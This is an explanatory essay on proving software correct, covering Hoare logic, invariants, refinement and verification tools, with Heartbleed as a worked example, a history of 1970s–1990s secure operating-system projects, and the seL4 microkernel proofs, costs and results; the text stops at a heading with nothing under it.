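# Proving computer systems correct, and why large networked systems went without proof

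## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its *specification*, a statement in logic of what the system must do. The system's code is called the *implementation*. The strongest form of proof establishes *functional correctness*, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. Engineers have applied the method to operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and parts of cloud services. Most software has no such proof, and its developers rely on testing and code review.

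Testing means running a program on some inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. *seL4*, a paper on the verification of an operating-system kernel of that name, gives a one-line example, in the programming language C, of what testing can miss: `if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`, where x, y and z are whole numbers. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, take both branches, which testers call full coverage. Yet the line divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0.

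A competent tester would try y = 0 here, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having thought of every case. Testing every input is impractical even for this one line. Two 32-bit integers have 2^64 possible pairs of values, so a machine running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years. A proof covers every pair at once because it treats x and y as symbols. Division by y requires y ≠ 0, and nothing in the program guarantees that, so the attempted proof fails at that step.

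### A server that echoes a message

Suppose a server has to send back the first `n` bytes of a message. The bytes that arrived sit in an array `msg`, at positions 0 to `len` − 1, so `len` is the number of bytes received. The number `n` comes from the sender, who writes it into the message. The reply goes into an array `out`, which for simplicity always has enough room. The code copies one byte at a time:

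```
i := 0;
while i < n do
    out[i] := msg[i];
    i := i + 1
```

The usual way to state what such code should do is a *Hoare triple*, a notation that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). In its modern form, {P} C {R} means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then R is true afterwards. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. For the echo server:

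{ 0 ≤ n ≤ len }  echo  { out[k] = msg[k] for every k with 0 ≤ k < n }

The proof must also show that every memory read is within bounds, because `msg[i]` has a meaning only when 0 ≤ i < len.

The loop is hard to reason about because it may run any number of times. The solution is to find an *invariant*, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A suitable invariant here is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n, that n ≤ len, and that out[k] = msg[k] for every k from 0 up to but not including i. In words, the server has copied the first i bytes correctly and has not copied too many. The proof has three steps.

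1. Before the first round, i = 0. The precondition gives 0 ≤ n ≤ len, and no position lies below 0, so there is nothing yet to have copied. The invariant holds.
2. Inside the loop, the loop condition gives i < n and the invariant gives n ≤ len. Hence i < len, and the read is legal. The copy makes out[i] = msg[i], which extends the equality to every k below i + 1. Since i < n, it is also true that i + 1 ≤ n. When i goes up by one, the invariant holds again.
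3. When the loop stops, i < n is false. The invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n, and "every k below i" has become "every k below n". That is the postcondition.

This is the whole proof, and it covers every message of every length. Without "n ≤ len" in the precondition, the proof fails at step 2, which requires i < len, because that doesn't follow from i < n. For example, if three bytes arrive and n is 5, the fourth round reads `msg[3]`, which is whatever lies next in the server's memory, and the server sends it to the stranger.

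The caller is responsible for meeting a precondition, but the code can't rely on an unknown sender on the network to do so. The code therefore has to establish n ≤ len itself, with a test that discards the message if n > len. Under the rules of Floyd (1967), a proof may add the tested condition to its assumptions on one branch and the condition's negation on the other. On the branch that goes on to the loop, n > len is false, so n ≤ len holds and step 2 works again.

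This omission was the Heartbleed flaw of 2014. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections for web servers. In 2012 it gained a "heartbeat" feature that lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends some arbitrary bytes and states how many there are, and the other returns an exact copy. The standard for the feature, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), required receivers to silently discard any message whose stated length was too large. OpenSSL's code didn't check this and copied as many bytes as the message stated. OpenSSL's advisory of 7 April (OpenSSL, 2014) described a missing bounds check that could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of memory to a connected machine.

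That memory could hold passwords and the server's own cryptographic keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), estimated that 24 to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. The fix added the missing hypothesis to the code as a check. In the copy of the corrected code hosted by ETSI, a European standards body, a new line drops the message if 1 + 2 + payload + 16 exceeds the length of what arrived. The sum counts one byte for the type of message, two for the length field, the payload, and sixteen for the shortest padding that the standard permits.

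The faulty version had been in public releases for two years. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the fault, because an honest sender always states the true length, and such messages run every line of the copying code without causing a failure.

A proof would have exposed the flaw, but only because the rules above treat a read past the end of `msg` as an error, which makes step 2 fail. If the rules instead modeled the computer's memory as one long row of bytes, with `msg` as only a starting point in it, every read would have a value and the copied bytes would equal the bytes in memory. The triple would then hold without any check, and the leaking server would have a valid proof.

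So the value of a proof depends much on the choice of what to state and what to model. *Operating System Verification*, Klein's survey of the field, places most of the remaining risk of a machine-checked proof in the step from what people want to what the formulas mean. "For every message there is a reply that fits it" and "there is a message that every reply fits" mean different things, but in logic they differ only by which of two symbols goes with which variable. Verification can establish that a program meets its specification, but engineers need inspection, prototypes and testing to judge whether the specification describes what people want.

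### Refinement

The specification of a large system is often a kind of program, much simpler than the system itself, and seldom a single formula. The proof then shows *refinement*, meaning that each behaviour of the detailed description also occurs in the more abstract one.

The part of an operating system that hands out pages of memory can be described at two levels. At the abstract level, its state is a set of free pages, say {2, 5, 7}, and the specification allows the operation "allocate" to remove and return any page in the set. At the concrete level, the state is a linked list, 5 → 2 → 7, and the code removes and returns the first page. The proof needs a relation between the two states, which here is that the list contains each page in the set exactly once and no others. It must then show that whenever the states are related and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step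 with the same result that leaves the states related. In this example, the code returns page 5, which the specification allows, and the remaining list, 2 → 7, matches the remaining set, {2, 7}.

The words "each of them once" are necessary because if the list were 5 → 5 → 7, the code would give page 5 to two users in a row, which the abstract version never does. Having no duplicates is therefore an invariant, and every other function that touches the list must preserve it. As *seL4* notes, invariants on shared data take a lot of work to prove, because the proof must cover the whole kernel and not just the functions meant to change the list.

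Once the code is proved to refine the abstract version, people can reason about that simpler version instead. If no two users ever hold the same page at the abstract level, the same is true of the code. Some properties, especially secrecy, do not carry over. For example, the abstract allocator may return any free page, so code that chooses a page based on the bits of a secret key is a correct refinement, even though it leaks the key to anyone who can see the page numbers.

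### Three ways to get a proof

The methods differ mainly in how much they automate, which depends on the logic they use. According to Klein, logics that can express little allow a great deal of automation, while richer logics make specifications readable but require human creativity in the proof.

In *model checking*, a program visits every state that a finite model can reach and tests the property in each. Nobody has to find an invariant, and when the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led there. For the echo loop without the length check, with n and len each ranging from 0 to 4, the checker has 25 combinations to try. It finds an illegal read when it reaches n = 1 and len = 0. With the length check in place, it confirms that all 25 combinations are safe, but this result doesn't cover messages of five bytes. Raising the limits soon produces too many states to check. If the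 model includes the contents of messages, a message of 16,384 bytes alone has more than 10^39,000 possible values. Engineers therefore tend to run model checkers on small abstract models, often of protocols in which several machines act at once. Checking such a model doesn't show that the real code follows it.

An *SMT solver* is a program that decides automatically whether any values satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic. Verification tools that use one take code with its preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and turn each step of the correctness argument into a formula. For the read in step 2 above, the solver looks for numbers with 0 ≤ i, i < n, n ≤ len and i ≥ len. None exist, so the read is legal for messages of any length. Without n ≤ len, the solver returns a counterexample such as i = 3, n = 5, len = 3. The work left for people is mostly annotation, such as writing the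 invariant. Solvers are less dependable on formulas about every element of an unbounded structure and on facts that need induction. They may keep running without producing an answer, and the user then adds intermediate statements until the solver succeeds.

*Interactive proof* is the most widely applicable method and takes the most labour. A person writes definitions and proof steps in a *proof assistant* such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, which checks each step and fills in the routine ones. In principle, the method can handle any kind of property and a state space of any size. When Klein wrote his survey, before any operating-system kernel had a complete proof down to its code, he judged that mainly interactive methods could express the full functional correctness of even a small kernel.

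These methods can be combined. Proof assistants can call automatic solvers for small steps, and a team may model-check a design before trying to prove the code correct.

### Why nobody has to read the proof

Proofs about software are long, detailed and repetitive, which Klein counts among the worst combinations for human error. A person checking such a proof line by line would probably miss mistakes. The remedy is to have a machine check it, but a proof assistant is a large program and surely has bugs of its own.

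Tools such as Isabelle rely on a small kernel to guard against false proofs. Only a handful of functions in the program can create an object of the type "theorem", and each corresponds to one axiom or one rule of the logic. The programming language forces every other part of the program, including the search procedures, to call those functions to get a theorem. A bug in the search procedures can therefore stop a user from proving a true statement, but only a bug in the kernel can turn a false statement into a theorem, and the kernel is small enough for experts to inspect. Some proof assistants also write out the finished proof in a standard form for a separate program to check. That program can be simple because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

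A proof's validity therefore doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The writer may be a professor, a student, a search program or a language model, and anyone who wants to rely on the proof needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. Many automatic tools, including most model checkers, offer less assurance because their users have to trust the whole tool. Klein remarks that such tools assume a benign user, who would not exploit a loophole after noticing it. That assumption is weaker when a program looks for proofs by trial and error, because a search that aims only for acceptance can find a loophole as easily as a proof.

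Even a perfect proof checker shows only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. For the proof to apply to the running system, the specification, the model of the hardware, the proof checker and any code that the proof leaves out must also be right. Together, these make up the *trusted computing base*. (Security engineers also use the term in a narrower sense, for the parts of a system that can bypass its protections.) For the echo server, the trusted computing base includes the compiler that turns the loop into machine instructions, the processor that runs them and the operating system underneath. The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware were correct.

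Such an assumption can fail in arithmetic. Hoare pointed out that machines treat numbers beyond their range differently. Some stop, some stay at the largest value, and some wrap around to zero. OpenSSL's repaired check, which rejects a message if 1 + 2 + payload + 16 > length, would fail on a machine that computes in 16 bits and wraps around. If a sender claimed 65,530 bytes, the sum would be 65,549, which wraps to 13. That is less than the length of almost any message, so the message would be accepted and the leak would return. On ordinary machines, C uses wider integers for this sum, so the real check is sound. If a proof assumed unbounded integers, the check could be proved correct for both machines.

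### Safety and liveness

A triple covers only runs that finish. Hoare's example program divides by repeated subtraction, so with a divisor of 0 it subtracts 0 forever, yet its triple is still true. Proving that a program terminates takes a separate argument, usually that some quantity decreases on every iteration and cannot decrease forever. In the echo loop, n − i is such a quantity.

Servers and operating systems are not supposed to finish, so the distinction needs a more general form. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) named the two kinds of property. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, such as the server sending a byte from outside the message. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, such as every valid request getting its reply. If a system violates a safety property, it does so at a particular moment,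 and a finite record of the run is enough to show it. No finite record can show a violation of liveness, because the reply might still come. Proofs of safety use invariants, and proofs of liveness use decreasing quantities or something like them.

Neither safety nor liveness is of much use alone. A server that never answers satisfies the safety property above. Liveness usually depends on assumptions about the program's surroundings, such as a network that does not lose every message. Many verification projects prove only safety, so a claim that a program is "proved correct" may not include liveness.

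### Where the ideas came from

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces most of these ideas to a talk that Alan Turing gave at Cambridge in June 1949. Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition, which is much easier when the total of each column is written down and the columns can be checked one at a time. He asked programmers to write down assertions about the states that the machine can reach, so that a checker could verify each separately, and added a quantity that decreases until the machine stops. His example computed factorials using only addition. Robert Floyd, apparently unaware of Turing's talk, arrived at the same method in 1967 and credited ideas of Perlis and Gorn. Floyd attached assertions to the arrows of a flowchart, gave exact conditions for each kind of command, and suggested that a program could one day do most of the verifying. Two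 years later Hoare adapted the rules from flowcharts to program text. His paper left out arrays, files and parallel execution, and he expected real difficulty with pointers, on which most operating-system code depends. He also wrote that proofs of nontrivial programs would not become widespread until far more powerful techniques existed, though he thought the rising cost of errors would eventually make them worthwhile.

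## The first attempts: secure operating systems from the 1970s to the 1990s

The US Department of Defense was the first customer for whom errors did that much harm. By the early 1970s its agencies were keeping classified files on computers that many people used at once, and the operating systems couldn't isolate those users from one another. "Tiger teams", groups whose job was to break in, succeeded against every system on offer, according to Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981). Ford Aerospace was a contractor that had built one of the intended replacements. The workarounds were expensive. An agency could buy a separate machine for each level of secrecy, run secret work for some hours and then purge the machine before anyone else used it, or clear every user for the most secret file on the disk. Repairing the existing systems didn't work, because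 in programs of that size some routine always broke a convention that the others relied on.

A panel of experts proposed putting everything that security depended on into one small program, the *security kernel*. The kernel would check every attempt to reach data, correctly decide whether to allow it, and be safe from tampering. Errors in the rest of the software would then no longer matter for secrecy, and the kernel might be small enough to prove correct, though someone would first have to define which attempts it should allow.

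### No reading up, no writing down

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied a definition in 1974 at MITRE, a research corporation that worked with the Air Force. In their model every file and every running program (a *process*) has a level, which consists of a classification such as Secret and a set of compartments, usually project names. One level is at or below another if its classification is no higher and the other level includes all its compartments. So Secret with {radar} lies below Top Secret with {radar, sonar}, while Secret with {radar} and Top Secret with {sonar} are not comparable, and neither may see the other's files. There are two rules:

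1. A process may read a file only if the file's level is at or below its own.
2. A process may write to a file only if the file's level is at or above its own.

The second rule protects against malicious software. The military trusts a cleared officer not to copy secrets into an unclassified file, but someone may have hidden code in the officer's text editor. The editor runs with the officer's clearance, so under the first rule alone it could read a secret plan and copy it, unnoticed, into a file that anyone can read. Such a program is called a Trojan horse.

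The proof that these rules protect secrets is an invariant argument, like the one for the echo loop, and the invariant is that the system is in a secure state. The remaining step is to show that each service the kernel offers obeys the rules. This is a much weaker requirement than functional correctness, because a kernel that refused every request or regularly lost files would still meet it. MITRE's own first kernel, for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer, was checked against the rules by hand.

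### UCLA Secure Unix

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to prove the code correct as well. It wrote a kernel in Pascal for the same minicomputer and specified it at three levels above the code. The highest level covered only who had which rights to what. The team planned to connect each level to the next with refinement proofs. Klein reports that it finished about 90% of the specifications and about 20% of the code proofs in four to five person-years.

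The team found significant security errors while writing the specifications, before they had proved much. But they called the code proofs painful and tedious, and advised waiting for better tools. The proofs were hard partly because the kernel's data structures depended on one another far more than the team had expected, so the invariants did too. Klein thinks this may be inherent in small kernels, because a part that could stand alone would have been moved out. The finished system was slow, in some cases ten times slower than ordinary Unix. The team attributed this to a compiler that didn't optimise and to the time spent switching between processes.

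### PSOS

The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) had a more ambitious design and even less proof. SRI International, a research institute in California, began it in 1973. *The foundations of a provably secure operating system (PSOS)* (Feiertag and Neumann, 1979) describes a method that started from formally stated requirements and gave every module a formal specification. The design covered both hardware and software in 17 layers, with user commands at the top.

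The lowest level of the design is the *capability*, a token containing an identifier for one object and a list of rights to it. A program can reach an object only by presenting a capability for it. The hardware marks each memory word that holds a capability with an extra bit, which software cannot set, and only two instructions produce capabilities. One makes a token with a new identifier and all rights. The other copies an existing token with the same rights or fewer. The argument that nobody can forge a capability is therefore short. Every token in the machine came from one of these two instructions, and copying a token never adds rights.

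Relying on that argument also requires checking that the real hardware has no third way to set the bit, and the PSOS project never reached that stage. In *PSOS Revisited*, Neumann and Feiertag (2003) wrote that it would be wrong to call PSOS a *proven* secure system, since the team had carried out only "some simple illustrative proofs". Klein could not establish how much of PSOS had been implemented.

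The missing code proofs mattered for one of the claimed benefits, that the design does not leak data a program leaves in memory when it ends. The specification language had no way to mention such data, so proving this about the design is almost trivial, as Neumann and Feiertag say. The proof applies to a real machine only after someone has proved that the code does nothing beyond its specification. Capabilities had seen little use in general-purpose computing by 2010, when *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010) announced that SRI and the University of Cambridge were taking up the layered design again.

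### KSOS

The Department of Defense wanted the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) to be a system it could use. Ford Aerospace began the work in 1977, with SRI as subcontractor for the mathematics. KSOS had to run existing Unix programs on a PDP-11/70 at least half as fast as Unix did.

The kernel had 34 calls, which the engineers specified in SPECIAL, the language from the PSOS project. An SRI tool turned the specification into well over a thousand formulas. Each formula was roughly the condition that information moves only to a destination whose level is the same as or higher than the source's. An automatic theorem prover by Robert Boyer and J Moore worked through the formulas overnight, so the engineers could change the specification by day and try again.

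This found flaws that several rounds of human inspection had missed. One was that a process could tell from the error message it received whether a process at a higher level existed, which a Trojan horse could use to signal to a lower level. Another was that the model lets a process write to a file above its own level, but opening the file also required reading its status, which is reading up. The designers changed the rule so that a process could no longer open such a file at all.

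The results still fell well short of a proof. In a status table from November 1979, 521 formulas had no proof, and in one from February 1980, 138 of 1,596 still had none. (The accompanying text gives 313 and 315 for runs in the same two months.) An unproved formula could reflect a real leak, a leak the designers had decided to tolerate and slow down, or a weakness in the prover. To help the prover, the engineers added facts about the system as axioms. For several runs, some of these axioms wrongly implied that access happened only between equal levels, and the prover accepted several formulas it should not have. Each step of those proofs was presumably valid, but checking the steps cannot reveal a false axiom.

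Funding ended before anyone ran the verification tools on the final specification, so nobody verified the design of the system that Ford Aerospace delivered. SRI proved one routine in the code, which compares two security levels, but only after simplifying it greatly. Ford Aerospace judged code proofs to be at least ten times harder than design proofs. A single kernel call could have as many as seven descriptions, from plain English to program text, and by the end of the project these were generally inconsistent. The system ran about ten times slower than Unix.

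Ford Aerospace called the tools for proving the specifications a major success, but *Unix (In)Security* (jbn, 1985), a message to other Unix users, described the proof attempt as "interesting but not too useful in practice". The message's signature matches the initials of one of the kernel's developers. Both judgments can be right, because the tools were good at finding errors but gave little assurance about the delivered system.

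One kernel of the period, William Bevier's KIT, did get a complete proof. Finished in 1987, it consisted of 620 lines of assembly source. It ran a fixed number of tasks and let them exchange one-word messages, with no shared memory and no way to start a new task. Klein calls it the first kernel that fully deserves to be called formally verified. KIT showed that the low-level detail of an operating system was not in itself an obstacle to proof, but size still was, and more than a decade passed before anyone made a serious attempt on a larger kernel. The first proof of a general-purpose kernel down to its C code, for seL4, came in 2009.

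### Class A1 of the Orange Book

Meanwhile the Department of Defense had turned the approach into a purchasing standard. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983, reissued in 1985), which everyone called the Orange Book after its cover, sorted systems into classes from D up to A1. A system in class A1 did nothing that a system in the class below, B3, didn't also do. The difference lay in the evidence that the developer had to produce:

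1. a formal model of the security policy, with a proof that its rules keep the system secure
2. a formal specification of what the trusted part of the system does, seen from outside
3. a demonstration that this specification obeys the model, by formal proof as far as tools allowed
4. an informal argument that the hardware and code match the specification

Developers also had to use formal methods to search for *covert channels*, which are ways of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as the error messages in KSOS.

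The fourth item is the step that UCLA had failed to complete and KSOS had dropped. The Orange Book left formal proof of source code to a possible future class beyond A1. This was realistic in 1983, but it limited what an A1 rating meant. A coding error like the missing length check behind Heartbleed could exist in an A1 system without contradicting any theorem about the design, and only review and testing could catch it.

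Few products reached the class. The first was Honeywell's SCOMP, whose design drew on KSOS. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification*, which examined SCOMP's proofs at the time of the evaluation, describes it as the first formally verified operating system on the market. "Verified" here refers to the design. Later products included Boeing's MLS LAN, a local network for data of different classifications, and the Gemini Trusted Network Processor.

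### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation made the most determined attempt to sell ordinary customers a class A1 system, which it designed for its VAX computers. KSOS had struggled to imitate Unix on top of a secure kernel. Digital's engineers avoided that problem by building a *virtual machine monitor*, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine ran a complete copy of one of Digital's existing operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX, with its usual applications. One virtual machine could hold Secret data and another unclassified data, and the kernel underneath only had to keep them apart and control what they shared.

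The VAX hardware wasn't designed to run guest operating systems. It has four levels of privilege, and a VAX operating system was written to use all of them, but the kernel needed the highest. The team therefore changed the processor's microcode, the built-in program that carries out its instructions, and merged the two highest levels of each guest system into one. The team built the kernel in layers, controlled every change strictly, and followed the A1 method of a formal model, a formal specification and an informal argument about the code.

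Timing was a harder problem. Two virtual machines that share a disk can communicate without exchanging any data, because one can keep the disk busy or leave it idle while the other measures how long its own requests take. The engineers responded with "fuzzy time", which made the clocks and other timing signals available to the virtual machines randomly inexact, so these measurements carried much less information.

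The kernel ran well enough for its developers to do their daily work on it. Digital cancelled it in 1990, before it had received a rating. According to its builders, this was because too few customers were ready to buy it, US export rules made foreign sales of such a secure system uncertain, and it lacked features that buyers had come to expect, such as networking.

The missing features were probably connected with the method, although the mathematics itself had not failed. Under A1, each addition to the kernel meant more specification, more proof and more to evaluate, while competitors shipped theirs without this work. The whole field also had a weak market. Neumann and Feiertag wrote in 2003 that demand for meaningfully secure systems had stayed surprisingly small until recently. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) still drew lessons from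 the project for later designers, including some about layering and keeping the trusted part small.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In May 1979, about six months before the proof runs on the KSOS kernel, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (whose ideas Floyd had credited) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification rested on a wrong idea of mathematics. They pointed out that mathematicians publish wrong proofs all the time. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. Proofs about programs, they argued, don't go through this process because they are long and shallow, and nobody would want to read them or tell a friend about them. A computer that printed "verified" after some hours of work would, in their view,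 give people nothing to discuss. They also expected the specifications of real systems to be long and untidy and to change constantly, with each change invalidating the proof.

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proof in programming, answered with a note whose title called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". He argued that programmers should develop a program and its proof together, so that both stay short enough to understand. This worked for elegant algorithms, but the kernels of the time were less elegant, and UCLA's team found that developing proofs alongside the design was often impractical.

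Proof assistants with a small trusted core provided a better answer. De Millo and his colleagues were right that people would not read these proofs, but experts do read the core, and every user of the tool exercises it, so the social process still applies to the checker. Their point about specifications still holds. In KSOS, the prover did not catch the false assumption, and a person had to find it. A formal specification needs readers who argue about it, just as a theorem does, but it usually has fewer. Machine checking also doesn't remove the work of revising a proof when the system changes, although it can immediately show which parts of the old proof no longer work.

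### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He thought the phrase "program verification" confused algorithms, which are logical objects that we can prove theorems about, with running programs, which are physical processes whose behavior we have to observe. The proof about the echo server shows that `out[k]` equals `msg[k]` if the machine copies bytes as the rules say, but deduction cannot settle whether a given memory chip does so. Fetzer concluded that a complete guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory.

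Ten researchers, including Neumann, protested in a letter to the journal that the article was ill-informed and dangerous. The logician Jon Barwise was more conciliatory. He agreed that the theorems are about mathematical models, and pointed out that this is true of all applied mathematics. Klein makes the same argument more bluntly. He calls the article "ultimately pointless" because the same reasoning would rule out any science that uses mathematics to make predictions.

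Fetzer is right that a proof covers a description of a machine and not the machine itself, and better proof checkers do not change that. But his reasoning is a poor argument against verifying programs, because it would also count against calculating the loads on bridges, which engineers do without deductive certainty about steel. Researchers can extend proofs to lower levels of a system. A set of papers from 1989, which Neumann and Feiertag single out, connected proofs about a processor design, a code generator and a programming language into one chain. The chain still ended at a description of the processor, and an attacker will look for what that description omits. Klein lists processor temperature, traffic on the memory bus and the timing of cache misses as ways for secrets to leave a system, and remarks that inventing a new attack only requires studying the model and choosing something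 it leaves out.

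## The seL4 microkernel

In July 2009 a Sydney team from NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales completed the kind of proof that UCLA's researchers had left about 20% done. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that the C code of seL4, a general-purpose kernel, refines the kernel's specification. They designed seL4 for embedded systems that people have to rely on, such as those in aircraft. Unlike the slow secure kernels of the 1970s, seL4 also had to nearly match the speed of the fastest unverified kernels of its kind.

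### A kernel of under ten thousand lines

An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where the hardware protects nothing from it, so one mistake in the kernel can damage anything in the machine. In a conventional system such as Linux, file systems, network code and device drivers all run in this mode. A *microkernel* keeps only the functions that cannot work outside it. It switches the processor between running programs, controls which memory each program can use, passes messages between programs, and delivers interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, which the kernel can confine.

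According to *seL4*, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. This is small enough for a complete proof, though the lines are harder than average. The parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another, as the UCLA team had also found, so the Sydney team designed the kernel to keep those dependencies manageable:

- The kernel works on one call at a time, on one processor, with interrupts switched off. During long operations it checks at a few chosen points whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, it leaves its data in a consistent state, deals with the interrupt and restarts the operation. The proof therefore hardly ever has to consider two activities interleaving.
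- Most calls have two phases. The kernel checks all the arguments and rights without changing anything, and then carries out the call, which can no longer fail. It never has to undo half-finished work.
- The kernel never takes memory for its own use after starting up. A program that wants the kernel to create something, such as a new thread, has to supply the memory from its own share. Programs can run out of memory, but the kernel cannot.

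seL4 represents rights as capabilities, as PSOS does, but it needs no special hardware bit. It stores the capabilities in its own memory, and programs can refer to them only indirectly.

### From the specification to the C code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The *abstract specification* defines what each call does but not how. Its scheduler, for example, may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. The *executable specification* settles such choices. Its scheduler searches a set of queues from the highest priority down and takes the first thread that is ready. The third description is the C code, which implements the same behavior with pointers and packed bits.

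The executable specification came from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close enough to logic for a tool to translate the prototype into Isabelle. The kernel designers could run real programs on the prototype in a simulator while their colleagues were proving properties of it. They then rewrote it by hand in C in about three weeks. Neither translation has to be trusted, because the proofs show that the C code matches the Isabelle specification.

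The two main theorems are that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. It follows that the C code refines the abstract specification. The proofs use the method shown earlier for the page allocator. In the model, user programs can change any memory within their reach in any way at any time, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

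If the assumptions hold, nobody can crash the kernel or make it run foreign code, whatever arguments they pass to it. It never reads past the end of an array, so a flaw like Heartbleed cannot occur in it. Every kernel call finishes. A program running on top of seL4 can still have any of these faults.

Most of the work went into invariants. One of them concerns the reuse of memory that has held kernel objects. Reuse is safe only if nothing in the whole system still refers to those objects, and searching everything would take too long. The kernel keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and before reuse it checks only whether the capability for the region has any children. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explain why this quick check is enough. In simplified form, the argument needs three invariants:

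1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. Every capability to an object in the region descends from the capability for the region.
3. If one object refers to another, the other contains a reference that leads back.

If the region's capability has no children, then by (2) no capability to any object in the region exists. By (1), those objects contain no references, and by (3), nothing refers to them. The check is a single comparison in the code, but every kernel operation has to preserve all three statements. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort on the refinement between the two specifications.

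### Down to the machine code

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, GCC, translated the C code correctly. The obvious way to remove this assumption was to use CompCert, a compiler that has its own correctness proof. When the team tried it, the verified kernel crashed because the instructions for the linker, the program that joins the compiled pieces, relied on behavior specific to GCC. A deeper difficulty was that CompCert's theorem applies only to programs that strictly follow the C standard, which kernels deliberately break, for example by treating a number as a memory address.

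The team therefore checked GCC's output instead. A tool translates each function in the finished machine code into logic, using a detailed model of the Arm processor, then uses two SMT solvers to show that the result refines the meaning of the corresponding C function. With GCC's mild optimisation setting, this worked for all the functions in the original proof except those that give the hardware special instructions. With the stronger setting that the kernel normally uses, it worked for 214 of 266 functions at the time of the 2014 paper. The milder setting makes most kernel calls 15 to 25% slower.

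The check turned up no genuine compiler errors. It is valuable because users have to trust only a much smaller checking tool and the processor model instead of a whole compiler. Other researchers had tested the processor model extensively against real chips.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel's abstract specification is long, and a reader cannot easily tell from it whether the kernel protects one program from another. The team therefore proved security theorems about seL4's specification. These theorems also hold for the C code because the code refines the specification.

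These theorems start from a *policy*, a diagram of which components may read from, write to or send messages to which others. *Authority confinement* means that no component ever gains more rights than the policy gives it. *Integrity* means that a component can change only what the policy allows it to change. Klein and colleagues report that the two proofs together took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of their estimate for proving the same properties directly about the code.

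*Confidentiality* was harder to prove, because one run of a system doesn't show what information has reached a component. The theorem compares two runs whose starting states look the same to a component P, and to the component currently running if it may send to P, but may differ everywhere else. If the two states still look the same to P after each step, no information about the parts that could differ has reached P.

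Refinement doesn't preserve secrecy when the specification leaves choices open, as in the page allocator example. The team had to remove all such choices that a component could observe, and then repair the existing proofs. It also had to replace the scheduler, because which component ran next depended partly on what other components were doing, and this leaked information. The new scheduler moves from component to component on a fixed schedule. The theorem holds only if the user turns off all interrupts except the timer's, so that drivers have to poll their devices, and gives no component the right to destroy something it shares with another.

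### What it cost and what it found

Klein and colleagues break the effort down as follows. Some of the figures come from weekly records and others are estimates.

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
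| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality, including the new scheduler | 3.4 |
| Machine code | 2 |

The functional correctness proof took about twenty person-years, eleven of which went into work specific to seL4. The work lasted from April 2005 to July 2009, not the twenty years that some press reports give. The proof was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle in 2009, and by 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

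The kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code. The paper compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, the international successor to the Orange Book. (The 2009 paper gave $10,000, which the team later corrected as a typing error.) Even the highest level doesn't require a formal link between design and code. The comparison favours proof, but a rule of thumb is weak evidence, and few developers seek such a certificate. For ordinary commercial software, the team used a standard cost model, which estimated that a kernel of this size would take four person-years without any assurance. The team expected that a second kernel of about the same size, built with the existing tools, would take eight person-years including its proof.

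Proving the refinement between the two specifications led to some 500 changes, about half of them to correct design mistakes such as missing checks on user input. Early use of the C code had revealed 16 defects before its proof began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were slips, such as testing for 0 when the interrupt hardware returns 255 to signal that no interrupt is waiting. Many of these slips could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The two defect counts don't fairly compare testing with proof, because the first 16 defects were found mainly through student projects and moving the kernel to another processor, not through a thorough test campaign.

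The verified kernel takes 227 processor cycles to pass a short message, not much more than the 206 that a comparable commercial kernel takes on the same board. In 2009 the team had reported 224 cycles for a hand-tuned shortcut that it had not yet verified. When it later verified the shortcut, it found a few faults in rare cases. The extra checks raised the time to 259 cycles, but further tuning recovered most of the loss.

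### Keeping the proof up to date

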